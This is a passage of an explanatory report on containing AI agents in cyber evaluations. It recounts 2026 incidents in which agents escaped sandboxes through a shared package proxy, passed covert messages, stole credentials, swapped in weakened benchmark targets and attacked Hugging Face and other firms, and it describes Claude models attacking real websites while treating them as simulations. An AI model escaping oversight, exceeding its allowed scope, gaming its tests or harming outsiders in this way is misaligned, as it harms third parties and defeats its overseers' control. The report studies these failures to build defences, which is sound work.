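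Finally, evaluators run these agents many times, and one escape is enough to do harm. Suppose a container held in 999 of every 1,000 runs. If the runs were independent, a single pass through ExploitGym's 898 tasks would have a 59% chance of at least one escape (1 − 0.999^898). Agents that share what they find would be more likely to escape, because one agent's discovery could help the others.

The usual reply is that a patched and correctly configured container still stops most escape attempts. The original SandboxEscapeBench results fit this view because, as AISI points out, every successful breakout used a weakness that was already public. Careful configuration would have closed many of these routes, and timely patching the others. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder similarly argues that the Hugging Face incident would have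 gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox.

The reply may well be true, but SandboxEscapeBench can't establish it. None of its 18 tasks uses a sound container with no planted weakness, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often such a container would prevent an escape. The reply also depends on evaluators getting the configuration right every time, and the default logins on AISI's own virtual machine suggest they won't. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluations took control of the machine beneath their sandbox, and the company then required microVMs in that research environment.

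A container that stops most escape attempts is probably good enough for a developer who runs a coding assistant on a machine with nothing valuable on it, but it isn't enough for an evaluator who runs thousands of attempts with a model chosen for its skill at exploitation. A patched, tightly configured container is still worth having as the inner layer, because it stops weaker attempts and adds a barrier that a stronger agent must get through before it reaches the virtual machine's defences.

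## Network isolation and the services an agent can still reach

A virtual machine helps keep the agent off its host, but the evaluator still has to decide where the agent's network traffic may go. In the Pixelmill example, a firewall blocks every destination except the package proxy. The agent's direct reach, meaning the systems its sandbox may contact, is therefore one internal server. Its transitive reach is much wider, because it includes everything the agent could get to by taking over or misusing that server:

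sandbox → package proxy → internet

Each arrow stands for a permitted connection. The sandbox has no permitted connection to the internet, but an agent that controls the proxy can use the proxy's connection. If the proxy runs on a machine that stores passwords for the evaluator's other systems, those systems are also within the agent's transitive reach.

### What an allowlist leaves open

An allowlist is a firewall's list of permitted destinations. People who write one usually judge each entry by what data could leave through it, according to *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), an article by security researchers at the software company GitLab. This works well against a program that tries to send confidential files to a stranger's server. A package proxy looks harmless by that standard because it is an internal machine meant to bring files in.

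The proxy is a program with flaws and an internet connection. If the agent takes control of it, all the traffic still runs over permitted connections, so even a firewall that works perfectly won't stop it. GitLab concludes that if an agent can take over an allowlisted destination, it can also reach everything that destination can reach. This hardly mattered for ordinary build jobs, which only download files, but an agent in a cyber-capability evaluation may be very good at taking over servers.

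For each entry on the list, the evaluator therefore needs to know where the service can connect, which credentials it holds and who else uses it. GitLab recommends treating any internal service that an untrusted program can contact as though it faced the public internet. It also suggests letting the proxy connect only to the package repositories it serves. That would greatly reduce what the agent can reach through the proxy, but the agent could still reach those repositories, and strangers can upload packages to many of them.

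### OpenAI's package service, April to July 2026

OpenAI gave each run its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. Some workloads had no internet access or tools. Others could read web pages through WebCache, a service that fetched them under central rules, or install packages through Artifactory. Many of the runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, and Artifactory could contact the internet. In its first public statement about the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) called the evaluation environment "highly isolated", which was fair only as a description of what the containers could reach directly.

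The first file that OpenAI knows of an agent writing to Artifactory dates from April 20. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to reach them through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there in the process. On May 12, another agent deliberately left a note asking for a file it needed. By May 13, other agents had found notes like this and were adding their own.

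In this case, the boundary between runs failed. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but the shared credential let each write files that the others could read. Separate logins, or a login that allowed only downloads, might have prevented this. It seemed minor at the time, but it gave the agents a place to store what they learned about their surroundings.

On May 26, agents used a flaw in Artifactory, and partly information from the notes, to make it send requests to the internet for them. The sandbox's own network restrictions still worked as designed, but the agents could get around them because nothing limited where Artifactory could connect. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload used WebCache to set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform with login tokens that people had exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the WebCache episode to the July break-in.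 The episode does show that the weakness isn't limited to package-download services, since WebCache was built for controlled browsing.

A month later, on June 26, agents working on ExploitGym exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into administrator access. They created their own accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the service. OpenAI's responders looked into an alert the next day but let the evaluation continue. The agents kept control of Artifactory until they overloaded it on July 4.

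OpenAI took the service offline on July 5 and had a rebuilt version running early the next morning, with the exploited functions blocked and no shared credential for new workloads. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the rebuild wiped the notes as a side effect. At first the repair seemed to hold, as three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new Artifactory failed on July 6.

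Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt Artifactory service came online, agents used it to reach a public bug-tracking site. OpenAI had closed off one way of taking over Artifactory, but the sandboxes could still contact Artifactory and Artifactory could still contact the internet, so the agents needed only another flaw to get out.

The notes came back the same day, even though OpenAI had removed the shared credential. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents could leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages. METR, which tests AI models and sent staff to OpenAI to study the incident, explains that Artifactory isn't specifically designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could see traces of other agents' downloads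 even before any of them tried to communicate.

On July 9, two agents independently took control of the virtual machine beneath their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, so it reached the internet through Artifactory instead. The controls had worked as a second layer of defense against an agent with full control of its virtual machine, but they couldn't stop it from using a service they had to let through. Agents then went on to attack Hugging Face and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company.

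It is hard to say how much effort the escape took. GitLab, writing two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, says the agent got out within an hour. That may be true of a single run, but by July agents had been probing Artifactory for two months. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, puts the full chain of events at 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). An evaluator who runs a few dozen agents for an afternoon faces a much smaller risk with the same model. But a stronger model might need far less computing, and GitLab points out that Artifactory is closed-source, so the agents found its flaws without being able to study its code.

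### The compromise of OpenAI's own cluster

While some agents were attacking outside companies, others were moving further into OpenAI's network. OpenAI says this activity didn't contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. The activity still shows how much of the network agents could reach through a service meant to supply packages.

The tampering began on July 9, when an agent replaced a trusted copy of an evaluation target in Artifactory, which supplied stored software to other machines. The replacement was meant to give the agent control of its assigned target if that target started from the altered copy. The system had failed to separate content an agent could influence from content that other machines trusted. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the substitute. If the agent's target had run it, the agent could have completed its task without exploiting the program it was meant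 to attack.

On July 13, agents took over the rebuilt Artifactory through another unknown flaw and stole the signing key it uses to certify administrator credentials. With the key, they could make new credentials whenever they liked. They also left the stolen material in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the network could read without logging in.

On July 19, in a separate evaluation, agents using a different internal model found that material and made themselves administrators again. The same day, agents exploited a recently published Linux kernel flaw to escape one of Artifactory's containers and take over its host machine. A kernel without that flaw would have blocked this route from the container to the host.

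The agents could move from that machine through the systems connected to it. They gained full administrator rights over a research cluster, a group of linked machines that supported OpenAI's virtual machine environments. Credentials they found gave them access to other internal systems, and they created public entry points that could have exposed a small part of the research infrastructure to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

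The boundary between one compromised machine and the rest of the cluster had failed too. A package service needs to store packages and fetch new ones, but it has no obvious need for a path to the company's store of secrets. Running it in a separate cluster with its own credentials would have limited what the agents gained. Instead, agents that began in sandboxes ended up with administrative control of part of the infrastructure meant to contain them. OpenAI reports no impact on customer data.

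### Must an attacker beat every layer at once?

OpenAI argues that if an evaluator's controls are independent, an attacker must "simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls". How much protection this gives depends on whether the controls are actually independent and whether the attacker has to beat them all at the same time.

Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluation has two containment layers, that each fails once in 100 runs, and that a breach requires both to fail in the same run. If the failures are independent, a breach occurs once in 10,000 runs on average (0.01 × 0.01), and the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or roughly 10%. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

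| Assumption | Both layers fail in the same run | Chance of a breach within 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The layers are independent | 1 in 10,000 | about 10% |
| A tenth of each layer's failures come from a service they share | about 1 in 925 | about 66% |
| All of each layer's failures come from a service they share | 1 in 100 | over 99.9% |
| The layers are independent, but agents pass on every method that works | 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% |

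Even a little dependence between layers makes breaches much more common. In the second row, only a tenth of each layer's failures come from the shared service, but breaches are still about ten times as common as with full independence. The chance of a breach also grows with the number of runs. METR reports that OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and even fully independent layers with these failure rates would have a 63% chance of at least one breach in 10,000 runs.

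OpenAI's sandboxes and network controls were separate layers in some ways, but both allowed contact with Artifactory, so agents could reach the internet without breaking out of the sandbox or defeating the firewall. They did so on July 8, a day before any agent is known to have taken over the virtual machine beneath its sandbox that month. A third layer with the same exception would have made little difference.

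A monitoring system is also less independent than it looks if an intruder can get its credentials by compromising the cluster. The agents read the monitoring tool's sensor credentials, but the tool had already raised an alert, and OpenAI doesn't report that they used the credentials to interfere with it.

The word "simultaneously" is harder to defend, because an intruder who beats one layer and keeps the method can work on the next layer later. The July 19 agents regained administrator access with a key that others had stolen six days earlier, so they didn't need to repeat the original attack. If the methods keep working, a breach in the table's last row only requires each layer to fail once in the 1,000 runs. This is almost certain, even though the two layers hardly ever fail in the same run.

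In July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to METR. The usual calculation assumes that each run starts from nothing, which was untrue in this case. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to learn something useful to the others, and the group reached milestones that no single agent could have reached alone.

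Runs can also affect one another through training. The agents that set up the new message board on July 8 used a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and its internet access existed. OpenAI believes this training reinforced the habit of using improvised channels. If so, wiping the server deleted the old messages without undoing what the model had learned about leaving new ones.

Removing shared services would close the most convenient channels between agents, but probably not all of them. Tom's Hardware reports that, besides the processor-cache channel described earlier, agents in the same OpenAI tests exchanged information through shared storage, competition for processor time and a store of security certificates in an offline copy of the web. Most of these channels were slow and hard to use, and OpenAI had usually pointed the agents towards them, so they are a much smaller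 worry than a server where any agent can leave a file.

OpenAI's argument holds in a weaker form. An attacker must get past every layer, and each one takes time and creates another chance of detection. But the attacker can get past them one at a time and keep what it gains from each. Evaluators can make this harder by rebuilding supporting services between batches of runs, replacing all the services' keys, and giving agents nowhere to leave files. They also need to look for any service that several layers allow traffic to reach, because one flaw in it can let an attacker bypass all of those layers.

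### The case for disconnecting completely

If the sandbox has no path to the internet, a flaw in a package proxy cannot provide one. JFrog instead favours keeping the proxy and repairing it quickly. It calls the speed of repair the leading factor in security and says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast repairs matter greatly to JFrog's other customers, but they help the evaluator less because its own agents are finding the flaws, and in July those agents needed only two days to exploit the next one. JFrog itself advises customers to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can access.

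OpenAI's later experience suggests that leaving even a few services reachable is risky. By August it had removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI set its own agents to attack these connections, the agents found flaws in almost all of them that gave limited internet access.

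In a real case on September 20, a research model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post, and its search tool wasn't returning anything useful. According to Diario TI, the model got limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates website names into network addresses, and used that access to put questions to a public chatbot. In the terms used here, this was an open path. The boundary around the DNS service failed because no control restricted which lookups the service would pass to the outside. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers.

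OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It says that neither training nor most testing needs such access, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Agents that must learn to browse use a stored copy of part of the web. When OpenAI tested this setup, its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

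The new environment isn't completely separate from outside networks either. OpenAI says it needs some connections to run and monitor its experiments. Cutting these too would create an air gap, with no network link between the data centre and the outside world. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argues that developers would then have to station research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubts that the extra security would justify the cost.

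This objection is strongest for training, which occupies huge numbers of machines for long periods. A single evaluation is easier to isolate, though commands still have to reach the sandbox and output has to come back. In the Pixelmill example, the model runs on its developer's servers, so the harness needs a connection to the model and another to the sandbox. The evaluator can at least make the harness the only system that exchanges data with the sandbox, and restrict what the harness passes on.

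Supplying packages is a more practical difficulty, because the evaluator can't predict every tool an agent will need. Cutting off internet access can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. The agent that first probed Artifactory in May had an ordinary spreadsheet task that was impossible without internet access. Before taking the sandbox offline, an evaluator should check that the agent can complete every task with what is in it.

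Preloading the packages, as in ExploitBench and Zero Energy, is the simplest solution. It removes the proxy altogether, at the price of larger sandboxes.

A read-only mirror offers a wider choice of packages. Staff copy a large collection of packages onto a server that sits inside the isolated network and has no outgoing connection. An agent that takes over this server gains no further access, provided the server holds no useful credentials and has no link to other internal systems. If a package turns out to be missing during a run, staff can check it and add it for the next one.

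The mirror must be read-only in a way that its own software can't undo. OpenAI's agents used permissions meant for installing packages to leave messages on Artifactory, so a read-only setting in the package service isn't enough. Storage that physically or technically blocks changes from the mirror would be safer, and a fresh copy of the mirror for each run would stop agents from using it to communicate.

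For a test like ExploitGym, the evaluator knows every target program in advance and can collect the packages each one needs. A few agents will still need a tool the evaluator left out, and they may score slightly lower without it. Removing the service through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet is worth that small loss, so a live package proxy is hard to justify in such a test.

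## How an evaluation exposes infrastructure owned by others

Once an agent leaves the evaluator's network, every machine it reaches belongs to someone else. Between July 9 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents took over an application on the cloud platform Modal, broke into Hugging Face's production systems and stored files in an account at a third company. All three companies had something the agents could use, although none of them was running OpenAI's evaluation.

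### Three roles that put an outsider at risk

Some outside companies run the tasks on their machines, which hold the vulnerable programs and execute whatever the agents submit. An agent that takes over one of these machines gains computing power and often an internet connection. Evaluators usually choose the company, as ExploitGym did when it rented Google Cloud machines. But an agent can also find a machine that somebody else has set up for a similar test, as happened on Modal.

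Other companies store the benchmark or its answers. For example, some Hugging Face users kept private files there related to the CyberGym benchmark. Such a host may not know that these files would be a target for an agent under test, because its users uploaded them and it hosts many others.

Software suppliers are also at risk, including package repositories, registries of container images (the packaged files from which containers start) and the makers of products such as Artifactory. OpenAI's agents attacked a copy of Artifactory that OpenAI ran itself and that had no connection with the cloud service of JFrog, Artifactory's maker. JFrog still had to repair the product for its other customers. Willison (2026) points out that the release notes for one version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

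Agents can also use the services of a company with none of these roles. The agents passed requests through a public service for testing web traffic and another that takes screenshots of websites. They also created almost a million web addresses, mostly with a link-shortening site, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a September investigation by researchers from several organisations. Although these services held no answers, they gave the agents a way to send data and run code outside OpenAI's network.

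### The application on Modal

On July 9, after getting out through OpenAI's package proxy, agents found a web application on Modal, labelled CyberGym, that accepted submissions without a login. They exploited it and gained root access (full administrator rights) inside its container. OpenAI dates the first confirmed root access to 11:34 UTC, but Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later recovered a root-level command from 04:01. By evening, two agents had an interactive session on the machine.

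*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face's technical timeline, describes how the application became the agents' base for the rest of the campaign. The machine had no direct network path into Hugging Face's cluster, according to the company's summary, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). But the machine was connected to the internet, and the agents used it to issue commands, store their tools and send traffic.

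The agents had root access only inside one customer's container on Modal's platform. The platform itself was not breached, and Modal has confirmed that its isolation held. The failure was in the security around the customer's application, which had no login and no effective limit on outgoing connections. As a result, the agents controlled a machine on the open internet that OpenAI could neither monitor nor switch off.

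That customer's identity is still unclear. Hugging Face corrected its account on July 30, saying that an unknown third party had deployed the application and labelled it CyberGym. Dubach adds that the application exposed an access point that the original CyberGym software doesn't provide. Anyone can put a benchmark's name on a server, so the benchmark's creators can't ensure that every copy is safe.

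A service like this needs much stronger protection than an ordinary website. Most web applications try to reject malicious input, but a CyberGym grader has to accept it, because the agent's task is to submit an input that makes a vulnerable program crash. Such an input may also take control of the container, so the operator should assume that every submission will.

One safe design would require a login and run each submission in a fresh microVM with no outgoing network access and no stored credentials. The microVM would return only the result and then be deleted. An agent could still take over the microVM but would gain little by doing so. Permanent containers with internet access are cheaper and easier to debug, which may be why someone building a small public test would choose them.

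The cloud provider's isolation can't replace these precautions. Modal's isolation protected Modal and its other customers but not Hugging Face, because the agents could use the customer's internet connection without breaking the isolation. A provider could block outgoing traffic by default for customers who run exploit code, if those customers tell it what they are doing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

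On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials that people had left in a public dataset. It confirmed that the credentials allowed changes to the accounts, then posted them on the agents' message board. Early the next morning an agent uploaded a malicious dataset. When a Hugging Face server processed it, the server returned its own secrets, including credentials for the production environment.

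Like the application on Modal, Hugging Face's dataset servers had to open files from strangers. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face's first account of the attack, calls the data-processing pipeline the place where AI platforms are uniquely exposed. The boundary between users' files and the production system failed. The servers could be made to run code hidden in a dataset, and they had access to credentials that were useful elsewhere.

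An agent first ran its own command on one of these servers at 16:07 UTC on July 11. The agents then installed a program that let them keep sending instructions through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker (a server process that handles datasets) to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

Much of this progress came from stolen credentials and ordinary configuration mistakes. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, one shared credential opened several clusters because a setup error gave it far too many rights. The workers could also reach a cloud service that issues credentials to the machines running on it. Hugging Face blocked that access after the attack.

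On July 12, the agents used stolen credentials to add the compromised application on Modal to Hugging Face's private network. The application belonged to an unknown person, and Hugging Face had no control over its security. From there, the agents could get around the network restrictions on Hugging Face's code repositories, and they downloaded four private ones.

Before Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, gained root access to at least one of the machines hosting those workers, and read an internal database. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls stopped 84 operations against its credential and key stores, but the agents still read one stored object containing 136 keys.

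Some of the worst outcomes did not occur. The agents had permission to change source code, and they altered a private repository and opened a draft change to it, but nobody merged the change into the product. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its published software and no bulk extraction from the database. However, OpenAI reports large-scale copying from Hugging Face's cloud environment on July 13, including the full history of one private code repository.

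### What the agents took, and what recovery involved

The published accounts describe the stolen benchmark files differently. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face counts five customer datasets with names and files that suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, counted three partial sets of CyberGym solutions and none from ExploitGym. OpenAI describes a 16 MB private CyberGym archive and a 731 MB private CyberGym file. An agent encrypted the 16 MB archive and uploaded it in pieces to a public dataset.

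These files may have been of little use to the agents. Hugging Face first described them as answers, then later said they appeared to be connected with the benchmarks. METR found that activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply on July 12, partly because the attack had produced nothing that helped the agents fool the scorer. The damage to an outside company therefore depends little on how valuable its files turn out to be.

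Hugging Face had no part in the test, but recovering from the attack took it a great deal of work. It closed the flaws, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and hired outside forensic specialists. It also reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens, still without knowing whose agents had attacked it.

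To investigate, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and the commercial AI models it tried first refused to help because the material looked like an attack. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The agents had disguised their data, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. A less thorough investigation could therefore have left many of them in use.

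Some of the stolen material also remained online. In September the Swarm traces investigators found Hugging Face access keys in the chains of shortened links, which had been public for more than two months. Hugging Face had revoked the keys in July, so they no longer worked, but it didn't know about the links until the investigators reported them.

### "Organization 1" and the substituted benchmark image

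OpenAI refers to the third company only as "Organization 1". The company's platform stores software packages and container images for its users. On July 9, agents found one user's login details in a public archive of pasted text. They used the account until July 13 to store attack files, stolen credentials and data from Hugging Face. The login still worked after someone had made it public, and disabling it would have been a simple control.

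OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1's data or systems beyond the use of this account. As with Modal, the agents took over something that belonged to a customer but did not compromise the platform itself. IMDA, Singapore's digital and media regulator, reports that the agents used exposed credentials to access four outside service accounts in total.

Agents used the account at Organization 1 to plant an altered evaluation target in OpenAI's Artifactory. They uploaded their own container image to the account, then exploited an unknown flaw to make Artifactory fetch the image and store it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. This was an attack on the benchmark's supply chain, the route by which its programs reach the machines that run the tests.

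OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the altered image, and METR's findings are consistent with this. Agents built easier versions of many ExploitGym targets and apparently got them into Artifactory's storage, but METR never saw Artifactory supply one in place of the original. Several agents volunteered to crash their own targets to test whether a replacement would load.

The substitution could have affected runs by uninvolved agents. An evaluator would have recorded a successful exploit without knowing that another agent had weakened the target program. In a similar incident on July 19, an agent took over the connection points of a live CyberGym target that other agents were using.

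An evaluator can prevent this kind of substitution by requesting each image by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, instead of by name. An altered image has a different digest, so the machine will reject it. The list of correct digests must be stored where the agents can't change it. After the attack, Hugging Face used the same kind of comparison to check the images and packages it had published.

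### The argument in four premises

The July events suggest a more general argument about why these evaluations endanger outsiders:

1. The evaluator tells the agent to exploit software, and the agent is able to do it.
2. An outside system holds something useful to the agent, such as answers, computing power or a route to other systems.
3. A path from the agent to that system exists.
4. The agent doesn't treat the system's ownership as a limit.

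If all four premises are true, an attack on an outsider becomes likely over enough runs, though not certain, because the outsider's own defences may stop the agent. Removing any one premise would defeat the argument, but some are much easier to remove than others.

**Instruction and ability.** The agents plainly had the ability, but their instructions were narrower than the premise might suggest. The ExploitGym instructions were to use one specific vulnerability, with a warning that other approaches would fail, and nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But an agent that can exploit a test program can use the same skill on a real one, and some of the steps in July took little skill, such as logging in with a published password. The evaluator could remove this premise by testing a weaker model or leaving the safeguards on, but that would defeat the purpose of the test.

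An agent has a reason to search an outside system if it believes the system holds something useful, even if it is wrong. Hugging Face did hold benchmark files, but the agents decided to look there before they knew this. An evaluator can make such a search pointless by writing new tasks and keeping the answers on a machine with no network connection, but the agent may search anyway. The evaluator also can't remove copies of older benchmarks that other people have stored. Keeping the answers offline wouldn't have protected the application on Modal either, because the agents could use it as a base whether or not it held any answers.

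Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that the incident was mainly an ordinary security failure. OpenAI had isolated its agents but let all of them reach a shared service with network access, which Horatau considers bad design, not an extraordinary hack. This fairly explains how the agents got out, and it means that evaluators can fix the problem with methods security engineers already know. It is less convincing as an account of the whole incident, because the agents then found and combined flaws in another company's production systems without human direction.

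Partial restrictions on web access do not remove the path to outside infrastructure. According to Swarm traces, the agents could at first load web pages but not submit forms or send data. They got around this by combining several public services, each harmless on its own. An evaluator that permits "read-only" web access should therefore treat it as possible write access.

Outside companies can make the path harder to use by requiring logins and limiting what each credential can do. Hugging Face could have prevented much of the damage this way. But it had no way to know the evaluation was running, and it would be unreasonable to expect every company to prepare for somebody else's test. The evaluator can protect all of them at once by blocking every route from the sandbox to the internet, including routes through services the sandbox is allowed to contact.

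Agents took part in the attack even though they knew that the systems belonged to someone else. METR examined 533 agents that were active on the message board as the attack gathered pace on July 11. More than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that doing so was outside the scope of their task and unethical. Swarm traces reports that agents also ignored a clear warning from Hugging Face that the data they were taking was sensitive.

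This doesn't show that most agents would behave this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, and only about 700 took part in the attack. Many of the others never found the message board, so their absence is weak evidence of what they would have done if they had. Dubach also cautions that one unusual evaluation, with a highly capable model and reduced safeguards, can't establish how often this will happen. But the argument doesn't depend on a high rate, since it took only one agent to find the 14 exposed credentials and share them with the rest.

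Training and clearer instructions can make agents more likely to respect ownership. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the harness and system prompt from its commercial coding product could reduce the models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. Evaluators should be able to get some of this improvement without switching the cyber safeguards back on. Even so, 1% of 700 agents is seven, and an evaluator that relies on good behaviour alone would depend on what those seven do. That number is only a rough guide, because the agents in July recruited one another and a smaller group might never have got as far.

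## Real systems mistaken for part of the exercise

An agent can attack an outsider's system while trying to do exactly what its evaluator asked. The Pixelmill agent that crashed the maintainers' demonstration website saw a site that looked just like its target, so its instruction to attack the target seemed to cover that site too.

A false statement about the environment makes this mistake more likely because the agent interprets everything else in light of it. Suppose a prompt says there is no internet access, and the agent therefore puts the chance that it is on the real internet at only 1 in 1,000. If each thing it observes is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, five independent observations raise that chance to only about 20% (odds of 3⁵ to 999), but ten raise it to about 98%. A false prompt can therefore excuse an early mistake, but it hardly excuses ignoring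 hundreds of warning signs. In practice, each observation is weaker evidence when a good simulation copies realistic details.

### One company name, three developers

Irregular had built a scenario in which a model helps a malicious employee get into a fictional company's production database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm's engineers checked the fictional company's name against real ones but missed a little-known website that used it. The network boundary failed because internet access was on, although it was off according to the prompts. Nobody had tested the connection or rechecked the name.

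Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real website in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the simulated target without finding the flag, which was the name of a user of the company's chat application. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found the real site. It downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted an account. It stopped only when the site's server no longer responded. It also found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there.

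The same name clash caused OpenAI's case. According to OpenAI, its model exploited a basic flaw in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. By early August, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

Meta has disclosed much less. In a statement carried by Shepparton News, the company said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the other company's internal systems. Meta promised a full retrospective (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta asking for the model's complete instructions,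 the exact misconfiguration, and whether the task could be solved as designed. Those details would help show whether the model made an understandable mistake.

Irregular says the disclosures following Anthropic's all concern the same underlying issue. Models from three developers therefore seem to have attacked the same website, which lacked several common protections. The attacks occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run.

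### The other three Claude incidents

Claude Mythos 5 was working on a different scenario when it found a document with instructions for a fictional company's developers to install a certain Python package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The model reasoned that if it published a package under that name, the company's systems would install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution. However, credentials the model found in the task had given it access to the real internet, so it used the real PyPI.

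The model spent most of the run trying to register a PyPI account. It needed an email address, then a phone number to get the email address, and it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the phone number. It then found another way to register and published a malicious package. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. Blocking outgoing traffic would have prevented all of this, and a simulated registry would have given the model somewhere harmless to publish. Outsiders have since confirmed part of this account, and *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) identifies the package as "mlflow-ui".

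An internal research model lost its target partway through a run because the machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. The boundary failed at the target machines, which had unrestricted internet access that the model could use. The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets, and broke into one company's internet-facing application. It later recognised a real company and stopped.

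Anthropic's first review of its transcripts missed the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 and came to light only in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a conflicting network address. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the exit command from working. After trying to give up seven more times, it left the test environment through the same kind of route as the research model. It used a password it found on a third party's machine to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. A working exit command would probably have ended the run before the model left the test environment.

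SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* names Irregular as the builder of all four evaluations. In an account published before Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, Irregular traced the issue to a single scenario. That explanation fits the incident involving a shared company name, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each incident. Better name checks would have prevented only one of the four.

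### How each Claude model responded to signs of reality

To find out why the models acted as they did in the first three incidents it disclosed, Anthropic restarted the recorded runs from chosen points, sometimes after editing the evidence, and observed what the models did next.

| Model | How it explained the real systems | How the original run ended | What changed its behaviour in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
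| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | The website stopped responding | Signs that it had no permission |
| Mythos 5 | A very elaborate simulation | Time ran out | An unambiguous statement that the server was real |
| Internal research model | A sealed replica of the internet, until late in the run | It recognised a real company and stopped | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real, or a way to end the task |
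| Early Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | It used up its token budget | Not tested |

Opus 4.7 understood that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It acted against the site in about 69% of unedited replays and in 67% of those where Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining cases were harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The model had not considered whether it had permission. When asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of samples, but when asked who had authorised it, it always said that nobody had.

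Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. When Anthropic showed each tool output from the run separately to fresh copies of the model, the copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly identified evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. In replays of the point where it committed to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share in which the model mentioned that possibility from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same share as without the stronger evidence.

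At another point, Anthropic asked the model how likely it was that its target was real. The model said 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when asked why it was continuing. Even a 5% chance should have been enough to stop it from publishing malware on what might be a public registry. It gave up its original route for publishing only when told directly that the server was live on the public internet, and in 22% of the replays where it was told this, it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

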